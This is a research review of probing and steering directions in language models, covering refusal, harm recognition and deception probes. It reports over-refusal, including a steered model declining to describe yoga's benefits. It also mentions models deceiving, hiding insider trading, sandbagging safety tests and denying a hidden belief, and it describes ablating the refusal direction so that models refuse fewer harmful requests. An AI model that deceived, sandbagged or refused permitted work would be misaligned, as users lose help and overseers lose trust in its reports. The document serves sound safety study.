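Suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers. The first is the sum of a truth signal (+1 for true, −1 for false) and a length signal (+3 for long, −3 for short). The second is the length signal alone.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| True, short | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
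| False, long | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| False, short | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of their means is (2, 0). Used as a probe, this direction ranks the short true statement below the long false one, so its AUROC is only 0.75. The direction (1, −1) separates the classes perfectly because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of length, even though that number carries no information about truth.

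The mean difference works better for steering. Adding (2, 0) to a false statement's activation gives exactly the activation of the true statement of the same length. Adding (2, −2) raises the first number by the same amount but also lowers the second, so the statement now seems shorter as well as true.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses a similar illustration to show a weakness of logistic regression, a common way to train probes. Its mean-difference probes were about as accurate as other probes but had more causal influence on the model's output. Researchers who decode brain signals face the same problem, since the weight a filter gives to an electrode may reflect noise to remove as well as relevance to the task (*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*).

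The model might not use either direction. If later layers respond only to the second number, adding (2, 0) does not change the output, and adding (2, −2) changes it only by altering the apparent length.

### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between a probe and the mean difference:

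w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. In the two-number example, every entry of Σ is 9, so the formula gives a direction proportional to (9 + λ, −9). The direction is close to that of (1, −1) when λ is near zero and approaches that of (1, 0) as λ grows. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in multiples of τ, the average variance within classes, which is 9 in the example.

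The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words against negative ones.

A direction could appear to steer better simply because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect K:

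K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

The KL divergence, K, measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities, and is zero if they stay the same. Sadeghi and Becker steered along each direction at six strengths, measured K on 200 neutral sentences, and interpolated to find each direction's effect at the same small K. This controls for disruption on neutral text, but one direction could still disrupt the model more than another on the test questions.

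In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave the same order in 59 of 60 cases.

For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. Geometry explains much of this gap. Directions at the probe end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard.

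For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, but the best directions for the two tasks still differed in all six combinations. With matched texts, however, the direction at λ = τ steered Gemma's truthfulness 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference, which had become much weaker. The study therefore shows that the best probe is not the best steering direction, but it doesn't show that probes always steer badly.

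Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A steering direction is a change in activations, so they mapped it forward from model A to model B. A probe is a scoring rule, so they mapped B's activations back to A and scored them there. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probe. The transferred steering directions, which were mean differences, kept 44 to 93% of B's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. These models may be more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is modest because the 12 comparisons reuse the same three models and nine were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

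### Readable directions with little influence

A direction may also steer badly because later layers barely respond to it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that a small push changes the probability of a concept's words by the product of three factors:

- **Capacity:** how sensitive the output is to that direction.
- **Responsiveness:** how much room the context leaves for the probability of those words to change.
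- **Alignment:** how well the push favours those words over others.

In four models, most of the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the available dimensions. These directions varied with the context. Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. These probes steered 17 to 118% better than ordinary ones, depending on the model, while median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

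How a researcher trains a probe can determine whether the probe passes a steering test. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes trained without a penalty on large weights relied mostly on directions with almost no causal effect on the output, while probes trained with the penalty relied on directions that did affect it.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But adding the mean difference, which steered well for Sadeghi and Becker, pushed the model the wrong way, so it refused less often and invented more answers.

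Another near-perfect detector was built from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words. Its cosine with the mean difference was only 0.11, and adding it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The choice of detector therefore affects whether the model's knowledge that a name is fake seems to control its answers. A direction built to promote refusals separated real from invented names at only about 0.7.

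The result was different for output format. One direction detected whether the model would wrap its JSON (a data format) in code-block markers, and adding that direction removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions removed them.

Some disagreements may be noise. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared probe weights with the estimated effects of steering. The two had opposite signs in 22 to 36% of direction-task pairs, but sampling noise alone would have produced more disagreement than that.

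### A capitulation direction in three models

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) argue in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* that directions which read a concept better are also more likely to matter causally. They studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions from a pool of 568 and used four kinds of objection, each with five wordings.

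To find a direction, the researchers compared activations within each question between cases where the model switched to a wrong answer (a flip) and cases where it kept the right one, then averaged the differences. They computed the AUROC on held-out questions and set a minimum of 0.70 in advance. In three models, they then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer.

| Model | AUROC | Original flip rate | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
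|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Three cases can't establish that AUROC predicts causal effect. If only one of the three directions had an effect and AUROC were irrelevant, that direction would still have the highest AUROC one time in three. The models also differ in size and family, and Aamir and Bin Adil give no intervals for the AUROCs.

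The two null results also differ in strength. The Llama interval rules out a drop of 4.8 points, but the Qwen2.5-1.5B interval does not. The two Qwen effects differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 (calculated from the intervals), so the difference could be due to chance. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, had an AUROC of 0.720. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that removing its direction would have no effect but postponed the test to limit spending.

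The cases support the narrower claim that removing this direction in Qwen2.5-7B reduced flips by about a quarter. Beating shuffled labels is not enough, because the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B did so and removing it still had no detectable effect.

Even the narrower claim needs a better control. Aamir and Bin Adil used the weak direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as their negative control. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would test whether the effect is specific to the direction they removed. That direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections, because flips and holds on the same question always came from different kinds of objection. Aamir and Bin Adil did not try steering, but they note that adding the direction should increase capitulation if removing it reduces capitulation.

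### Many vectors with the same effect

Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is the only one that works. In the two-number example, suppose later layers respond only to the first number. Then adding (2, 0), (2, −2) or (2, 50) has the same effect, and no test of the model's behaviour can distinguish them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for language models. For a small push of strength α along a vector v,

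change in logits ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives another vector with the same effect, so there are infinitely many.

The experiment covered two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, with ten random perpendicular vectors per trait. Adding one of these vectors to the steering vector changed classifier scores of the generated text by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. But in the Qwen model, the added vector moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as the steering vector had.

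Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that a random replacement vector moved the logits further than adding a perpendicular vector did. But a random vector of the same length is about √2 times as far from the original as the original plus a perpendicular vector. The difference in distance alone would give a ratio of 0.71 between the added vector's effect and the random vector's, and the Qwen ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. The Llama ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that the added vectors had less effect there.

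The argument also requires v₀ to have no effect on any prompt, although J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inactive dimensions from how activations varied across 200 prompts, without measuring J. Since 200 points can vary in at most 199 dimensions, most of the models' thousands of dimensions would have looked inactive whatever J was.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence that different vectors can steer equally well. Braun used seven types of prompt to make steering vectors for 36 sets of behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly overall. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that this happens because the output in any one context is insensitive to most dimensions. The dimensions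 that affect the output change with context, so two vectors that work equally well on one set of prompts may perform differently on another.

A researcher can therefore claim that adding a particular vector makes text more formal, but not that the vector is "the" formality direction. To claim that, the researcher would need to specify a condition that only one direction meets and show that the alternatives fail it.

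### Finding the same direction twice

Even with a fixed method, such as taking the mean difference, a new set of examples may give a different direction. A split-half test can reveal this by computing a direction from each half of the examples and comparing the two with cosine similarity instead of a correlation.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception, from stories written by language models. Directions from eight stories per side classified new stories well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two such directions extracted from separate stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to 0.91–0.93, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for 16 times as much data. Directions from the two halves of the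 full set of 1,000 stories per side had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

A direction can classify well before it is stable, because classification doesn't require the exact direction. Noise spread over thousands of dimensions can rotate a direction a long way while leaving enough of the real difference to rank most examples correctly. The same noise lowers the cosine between directions found by different methods, an effect called attenuation. So if each method's own directions have a cosine of only 0.4 when re-estimated from fresh examples, a cosine of 0.4 between the two methods isn't evidence that they have different targets.

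In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the agreement between sentiment directions computed from separate halves of the messages, in four models. They kept all messages on the same topic in the same half so that shared topics could not inflate the agreement. Agreement was 0.737 to 0.870 in English, 0.589 to 0.762 in Hausa, and 0.101 to 0.399 in Yoruba. In the model with the lowest Yoruba agreement, a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of messages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Mean differences were more reproducible than probe weights in all 23 comparisons.

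A reproducible direction may still represent something other than the intended concept. In one model, a Yoruba sentiment direction had an agreement of 0.943, but its absolute cosine similarity with a sentence-length direction was 0.997. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where this similarity was 0.15 or more.

### What each outcome permits

The rules below assume that the direction is reproducible and that the researcher tested the probe on new examples. Steering along the direction should also change the target behavior more than steering along random directions with the same side effect. For example, Sadeghi and Becker's steering towards "unknown" raised abstentions on uncertain wrong answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random direction.

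| Outcome | Claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Read and steer | This direction carries information about X, and adding it changes behaviour related to X on the tested prompts | It is the only such direction, or the model normally relies on it |
| Read only | Information about X is present at this layer | The model uses that information, or never uses it |
| Steer only | Adding this vector changes behaviour related to X | The vector represents X |
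| Neither | This direction, at this layer and these strengths, gave no evidence for the claim | The model does not represent X |

*Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone. To claim that the model normally relies on a direction, a researcher also needs to show that removing it weakens the behaviour more than removing random directions does.

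After a "read only" result, the researcher should try intervening along the mean difference and along the direction of a probe trained with a penalty on large weights before concluding that the information has no influence. After a "steer only" result, a likely explanation is that the vector only promotes certain words, so the researcher should check behaviour that doesn't depend on those words. If neither reading nor intervening succeeds, the intervals show how large an effect the experiment could have missed, and a positive control shows whether the method can find a direction known to exist.

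## Refusal: behaviour, harm recognition and internal directions

A chat model may decline a request because it recognises the request as harmful, lacks an ability, is missing information or is generally too cautious. Researchers who look for "refusal" inside a model therefore have to choose among at least four constructs.

| Construct | Example | Measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
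| Declining harmful requests | The model won't explain how to rob someone | Share of harmful requests it declines | A model that declines everything gets a perfect score |
| Judging a request harmful | The model answers "yes" when asked whether a request could cause harm | Answers to that question, or a probe for harmfulness | The model may recognise the harm and still help |
| Declining harmless requests (over-refusal) | The model won't say how to get rid of bed bugs | Share of harmless requests it declines | A model that answers everything gets a perfect score |
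| Style of the reply | The model says it is only a text-based AI, not that the act is illegal | Sorting replies by the reason they give | The stated reason may not be the real cause |

### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared this method with human judgement. Three of them labelled a model's replies to 450 prompts, and all three agreed on 401. On those, the phrase search matched the human label in 90.0% of cases, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, in 96.3%.

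In the other 49 replies, it is unclear what counts as a refusal. For example, when asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend likes. WildGuard classified this as a refusal, while the human labellers disagreed with each other. When Joad and colleagues settled such cases by majority vote, WildGuard's agreement with the human labels over all 450 replies was 89.5%. Pairs of humans agreed 89.7 to 95.3% of the time, so a better classifier could not improve much on this without a clearer definition of refusal.

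A model can also refuse less often without starting to help. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, sort replies into refusals, real answers, and output that is incoherent or only partly responsive. In one experiment, 56% of a model's replies were incoherent or only partly responsive, although a standard single score made the model look largely safe.

### Refusal benchmarks often disagree

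*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Meera Desai and colleagues (September 2026), covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which models scored too much alike and four with answer-format problems, then correlated the model rankings from every pair of the remaining 48. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models fairly consistently, but correlations between refusal benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. A model that looks strict on one refusal benchmark may therefore look lax on another.

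Desai and colleagues argue that refusal may have several dimensions, so the disagreement need not mean that the benchmarks are badly made. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. A model could similarly be strict about crime and lax about medical advice. Two benchmarks that cover these topics in different proportions would then rank models differently, even if both were accurate. In that case, researchers should specify the dimensions and test whether the benchmarks agree on each one.

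### Over-refusal as a discriminant test

Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless requests, often ones that sound dangerous. Desai and colleagues found a strong tendency for models that did better on refusal to do worse on over-refusal. They also predicted whether models would pass individual test items, first assuming one underlying trait for a pair of benchmarks and then a separate trait for each. Assuming separate traits raised the AUROC by 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark, but by only 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. They treat this as a rare case in which benchmarks distinguish two safety concepts.

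However, a strong inverse relation between two measures is poor evidence that they measure different things. If models differed only in caution, the more cautious ones would do well on refusal and badly on over-refusal, and that single trait would explain both scores. The item-level comparison can't rule this out, because its one-trait version can't represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. Reversing one set of scores before making the comparison, as Desai and colleagues did for two other safety concepts, would be a fairer test.

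Suppose model A declines 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while model B declines 80% and 5%. A scores better on the refusal benchmark and B on the over-refusal benchmark. The gap between the two rates is 55 points for A and 75 for B, so B is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while A is mainly more inclined to decline requests of either kind.

If disabling a component such as an attention head lowers refusal rates equally for harmful and harmless requests, the component contributes to general caution. Only a larger drop for harmful requests would support the claim that it helps the model refuse harm specifically, so a study that tests only harmful requests can't distinguish between these two roles.

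### Score format predicts agreement better than concept

Desai and colleagues also tested for a method effect. They took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which use three score formats: multiple choice, free answers compared with a fixed label, and free answers graded by a language model. They then predicted how well two benchmarks' rankings would correlate from whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. In simplified form, the regression is

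correlation between rankings = a + b₁ × (same concept) + b₂ × (same format)

The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format, so sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. Both coefficients were significant under a partial Mantel test, which shuffles the benchmarks and checks how often the shuffled data produce a coefficient as large as the real one. When formats were grouped only by whether a language model graded the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

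The second result is harder to interpret because many refusal benchmarks use a language model as the grader, so format and concept overlap and a regression can't cleanly separate their effects. A more informative case is a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the free-answer refusal benchmarks. That may be a method effect, but picking the right option could also be closer to judging harm than to declining a request, in which case the format changed what the benchmark measured.

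### A contrast that changes two things at once

Research on the internal side of refusal mostly starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the paper took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It reported that this direction controlled refusal, since adding it made models refuse harmless requests and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones.

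The trouble with this contrast is that chat models decline most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two groups of prompts differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Let h be the change in activations that comes from harmfulness and r the change that comes from refusal. If the two simply add up, the average activations relative to an ordinary answered request are:

| | Model declines | Model answers |
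|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | h + r | h |
| **Harmless request** | r | 0 |

The usual contrast compares opposite corners of this table and yields h + r. If h and r are perpendicular and equally long, h + r has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it will seem to work for both harm recognition and refusal. Steering with h + r doesn't separate them either, since the model may decline because the r part triggers a refusal directly or because the h part makes the request seem harmful. To isolate refusal, researchers have to compare declined and answered requests that are equally harmful.

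The wording of a refusal can't show whether the model treats the subject as harmful. One model that Arditi and colleagues steered declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. It may have come to treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have produced the usual wording of a refusal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four combinations in the table. They read activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some markers that the chat format adds. At each position, they located one cluster of refused harmful requests and another of answered harmless requests. They then checked which cluster the answered harmful requests were closer to, and did the same for the refused harmless requests.

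In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model's activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's decision to answer or decline at the end of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster at the first position and to the answered cluster at the second. Harmless requests that the model declined switched from the harmless cluster to the declined one.

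Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models decline harmless requests, so the refusal rate couldn't be used to distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The harm direction therefore does more than promote refusal words, since it also produced an affirmative answer.

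The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless instruction and a typical refusal word. Replying to a reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a blog post about the work, the researchers agreed that the direction may act shallowly, by making the model produce refusal words. Their results for harmful instructions fit this explanation, since adding the refusal direction produced "No" for those too, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. Read literally, that answer would mean that the direction made a harmful request seem harmless. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B", with their meanings swapped half the time, would remove the ambiguity.

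*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the same idea in other models, with mixed results. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the harm direction reversed no judgements in a stricter test on Llama, which matched the size of the added vector and used random directions for comparison.

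### How far apart the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Both compared a harm direction from the end of the instruction with a refusal direction from later in the text, so the nearly perpendicular angles may partly reflect the difference in position, not just the difference between harm and refusal.

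In GPT-OSS-20B, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.977 when both came from the last token of the instruction. The directions came from overlapping sets of prompts and were bound to be similar, so Reblitz-Richardson doesn't treat this as a finding about the model. The cosine was 0.49 at a point within the model's written reasoning, where the overlap was smaller. The cosine can also vary by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) found that it peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell in the late layers.

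The cosine could also be low because the harm direction tracks something other than harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the score along that direction depended mainly on the instruction's last token. Such a direction could separate harmful from harmless prompts just because the two sets end in different punctuation, and there would be no reason to expect it to resemble a refusal direction. Comparing only instructions that end in the same token avoids this problem.

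A low cosine also does not show that refusal ignores harm recognition, since a model can read harm from one direction and write its decision along another. Reblitz-Richardson tested this causally in OLMo-3-7B by patching only the directions that carry moral content, using 42 pairs of matched requests, and measuring how much of the full effect remained. With 16 such directions, 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement remained, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. With the harm direction alone, 33% of the effect on refusal remained. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm and little other moral content, though a related estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal has a confidence interval that includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement remained.

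As with harm, a model can recognise that a question has no valid answer and still not refuse it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports a low cosine similarity between the internal directions for this recognition and for refusal, on mathematics and coding questions in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others are refusals of incomplete requests, requests for abilities the model lacks, and questions that treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions computed for the same kind from separate prompts had average cosines of at least 0.97, so noise doesn't explain the differences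 between kinds.

Ten of the directions subtract the same average for harmless prompts, so a cosine of 0.5 between two of them does not by itself show a shared refusal component. In a typical pair in this study, the two kinds of declined request are about as far from each other as each is from the harmless requests. The three averages then form a roughly equilateral triangle, and the cosine of its 60-degree angles is 0.5. The cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes does indicate a close relation, while the 0.13 between incomplete requests and general safety refusals indicates a real difference.

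The study also includes contrasts in which refusal varies but the label "harmful" or "harmless" stays fixed. All of them use the same position, just before the reply, so they avoid comparing different tokens.

| Contrast in Gemma 2 9B | What it changes | Cosine with the usual contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Declined harmful minus answered harmless (usual) | Harmfulness and refusal | 0.92 when repeated |
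| Declined harmful minus answered harmful | Refusal | 0.47 |
| Declined harmless minus answered harmless | Refusal | 0.10 |

If harmfulness and refusal simply added up, the last two contrasts would both give r and would point in almost the same direction, but their cosine was only 0.24 to 0.28. The model may use different internal processes to decline harmful and harmless requests. Alternatively, harmfulness may vary within each label, since the harmful requests a model declines are probably more severe than those it answers, and the harmless requests it declines probably sound worse than those it answers. Comparing requests rated equally severe would help distinguish these explanations.

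**Steering.** All 11 directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with them, despite the different angles of the directions. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 88% of harmless ones with every direction. Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because rates close to 100% leave little room to differ. At about a third of that strength, Gemma still refused between 91 and 99% of harmful requests, but its refusals of harmless requests ranged from 38 to 82%. Directions for safety refusals increased refusals of harmless requests faster than directions for incomplete or impossible requests did.

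Disabling a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one. Without the direction for safety refusals, Gemma declined at most 15% of the requests it had previously declined in each safety category. It still declined 34 to 45% in the four categories unrelated to safety, so that direction can't account for all refusals.

The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, every reply to a harmful request cited the model's own limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the first direction mostly produced safety reasons.

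Joad and colleagues then rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different reason for refusing, and rebuilt the directions. One of the six rewrites clearly raised the number of replies that cited the model's limits, from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five changed the count by seven or fewer, which could be chance.

### A partial matrix for refusal

The next table arranges these results by cell type in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix is only partial because the studies used different models and prompts. A cosine between directions and a correlation between model rankings are also different quantities, so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared.

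| Kind of cell | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct, same method | Directions for one kind of refusal, from separate prompts | Cosine of 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Same construct, different methods | Refusal benchmarks with different formats | Often weak agreement |
| Same construct, different methods | Harm direction and stated judgement of harm | Steering changes the judgement in some models |
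| Same construct, different methods | Over-refusal benchmark and a direction for declining harmless requests | Empty |
| Different constructs, same method | Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks | Strong inverse relation |
| Different constructs, same method | Harm and refusal directions | Cosine of 0.1 to 0.98, depending on position and contrast |
| Different constructs, different methods | Stated judgement of harm and refusal direction | No clear result, because "No" has two meanings |
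| Different constructs, different methods | Harm direction and rate of declining, with refusal direction held fixed | Empty |

A single experiment could fill the main gaps. For each request, researchers would record whether the model declines it, whether the model says it could cause harm, and how high it scores along a refusal direction and a harm direction. This would measure both refusal and harm recognition in two ways, through the model's behaviour and through an internal direction. The sample would need plenty of harmless requests that the model declines and harmful ones that it answers, since otherwise refusal and harm recognition would vary together. Both directions should come from the same token position and from prompts outside the sample.

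If harm recognition and refusal are distinct, the harm direction should correlate more strongly with the model's stated judgement of harm than with whether the model refuses, and the refusal direction should show the opposite pattern. Including over-refusal would require a separate analysis of the harmless requests, because only harmless requests can be over-refused.

Certain directions control how readily a chat model declines both harmless and harmful requests. There is fairly good evidence that some models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to decline, although how separate the two look depends heavily on where and how researchers measure them. Refusal as a whole is not one direction, because different kinds of refusal have different directions and some persist without the safety direction. To call any of these directions the model's recognition of harm, researchers would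 need to show that it changes the model's judgement of harm, and not only its willingness to answer.

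## Deception probes: what the labels make them detect

Deception is harder to identify than refusal, which is visible in a model's reply, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. To train a deception probe, researchers must still label every example as deceptive or honest. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups, so the labels determine which construct it measures, regardless of the probe's name.

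### Four labels for one false sentence

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt tells a model that it is a staunch conspiracy theorist, and the model then says that the government faked the 1969 Moon landing. The prompt describes a character but doesn't tell the model to deceive anyone. Four common labelling schemes give the model's statement different labels.

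| Scheme | Question behind the label | Label for the Moon landing line |
|---|---|---|
| Told to deceive | Did the prompt ask for deception? | Honest |
| Stated something false | Is the statement untrue? | Deceptive |
| Stated something it does not believe | Does the statement contradict the model's belief? | Depends on whether the belief is the assistant's or the character's |
| Described itself as deceptive | Does the model say that it is deceiving? | Probably honest, since a model that stays in character would deny it |

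Researchers disagree about the belief label. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety, because users see the same falsehood regardless of why the model produces it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in that context. They warn that a model may sincerely adopt the false belief through role-play, in which case the Moon landing line would not be a lie.

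### Training a probe on pairs of instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, labelled each example by the instruction given to the model, which was to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. After both instructions, they inserted the same true statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as the model's reply. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations at each token of the reply to predict which instruction the model had received.

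The researchers left out the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe therefore has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. To score a new reply, the researchers average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

In the first results, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception not in its training data, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. On a role-play dataset, it caught 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code had set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend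 on a threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the statements inserted in the training data contain no actual deception, and that the probe partly responds to whether a scenario is about deception at all. A high AUROC on new scenarios shows that a direction learned from instructions also separates many deceptive replies from honest ones, but it does not show which difference between them the probe detects.

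### Benchmarks that define lies by belief

Two benchmarks label replies by comparing them with what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first ask a model a question neutrally to find out its belief, then pressure it to say something else. A reply counts as dishonest if it contradicts the belief, even if the belief is wrong. This separates honesty from accuracy, and they found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

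Even MASK doesn't elicit a belief for every example. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK's six categories. In one of them, the prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. MASK has no neutral question to elicit the model's belief in that category and treats those facts as the belief.

The other benchmark, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), covers six scenarios and defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Instruction-pair probes were close to chance in many of its settings, but some of the labels are doubtful. In one scenario, a wrong answer to a harmfully worded question about hazardous knowledge counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the wording is harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. Its answers differed from the key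 for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, so some of the supposed lies may be correct answers.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney and colleagues tried to create some by training models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The team kept only the replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They acknowledge a circularity in this, since establishing a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.

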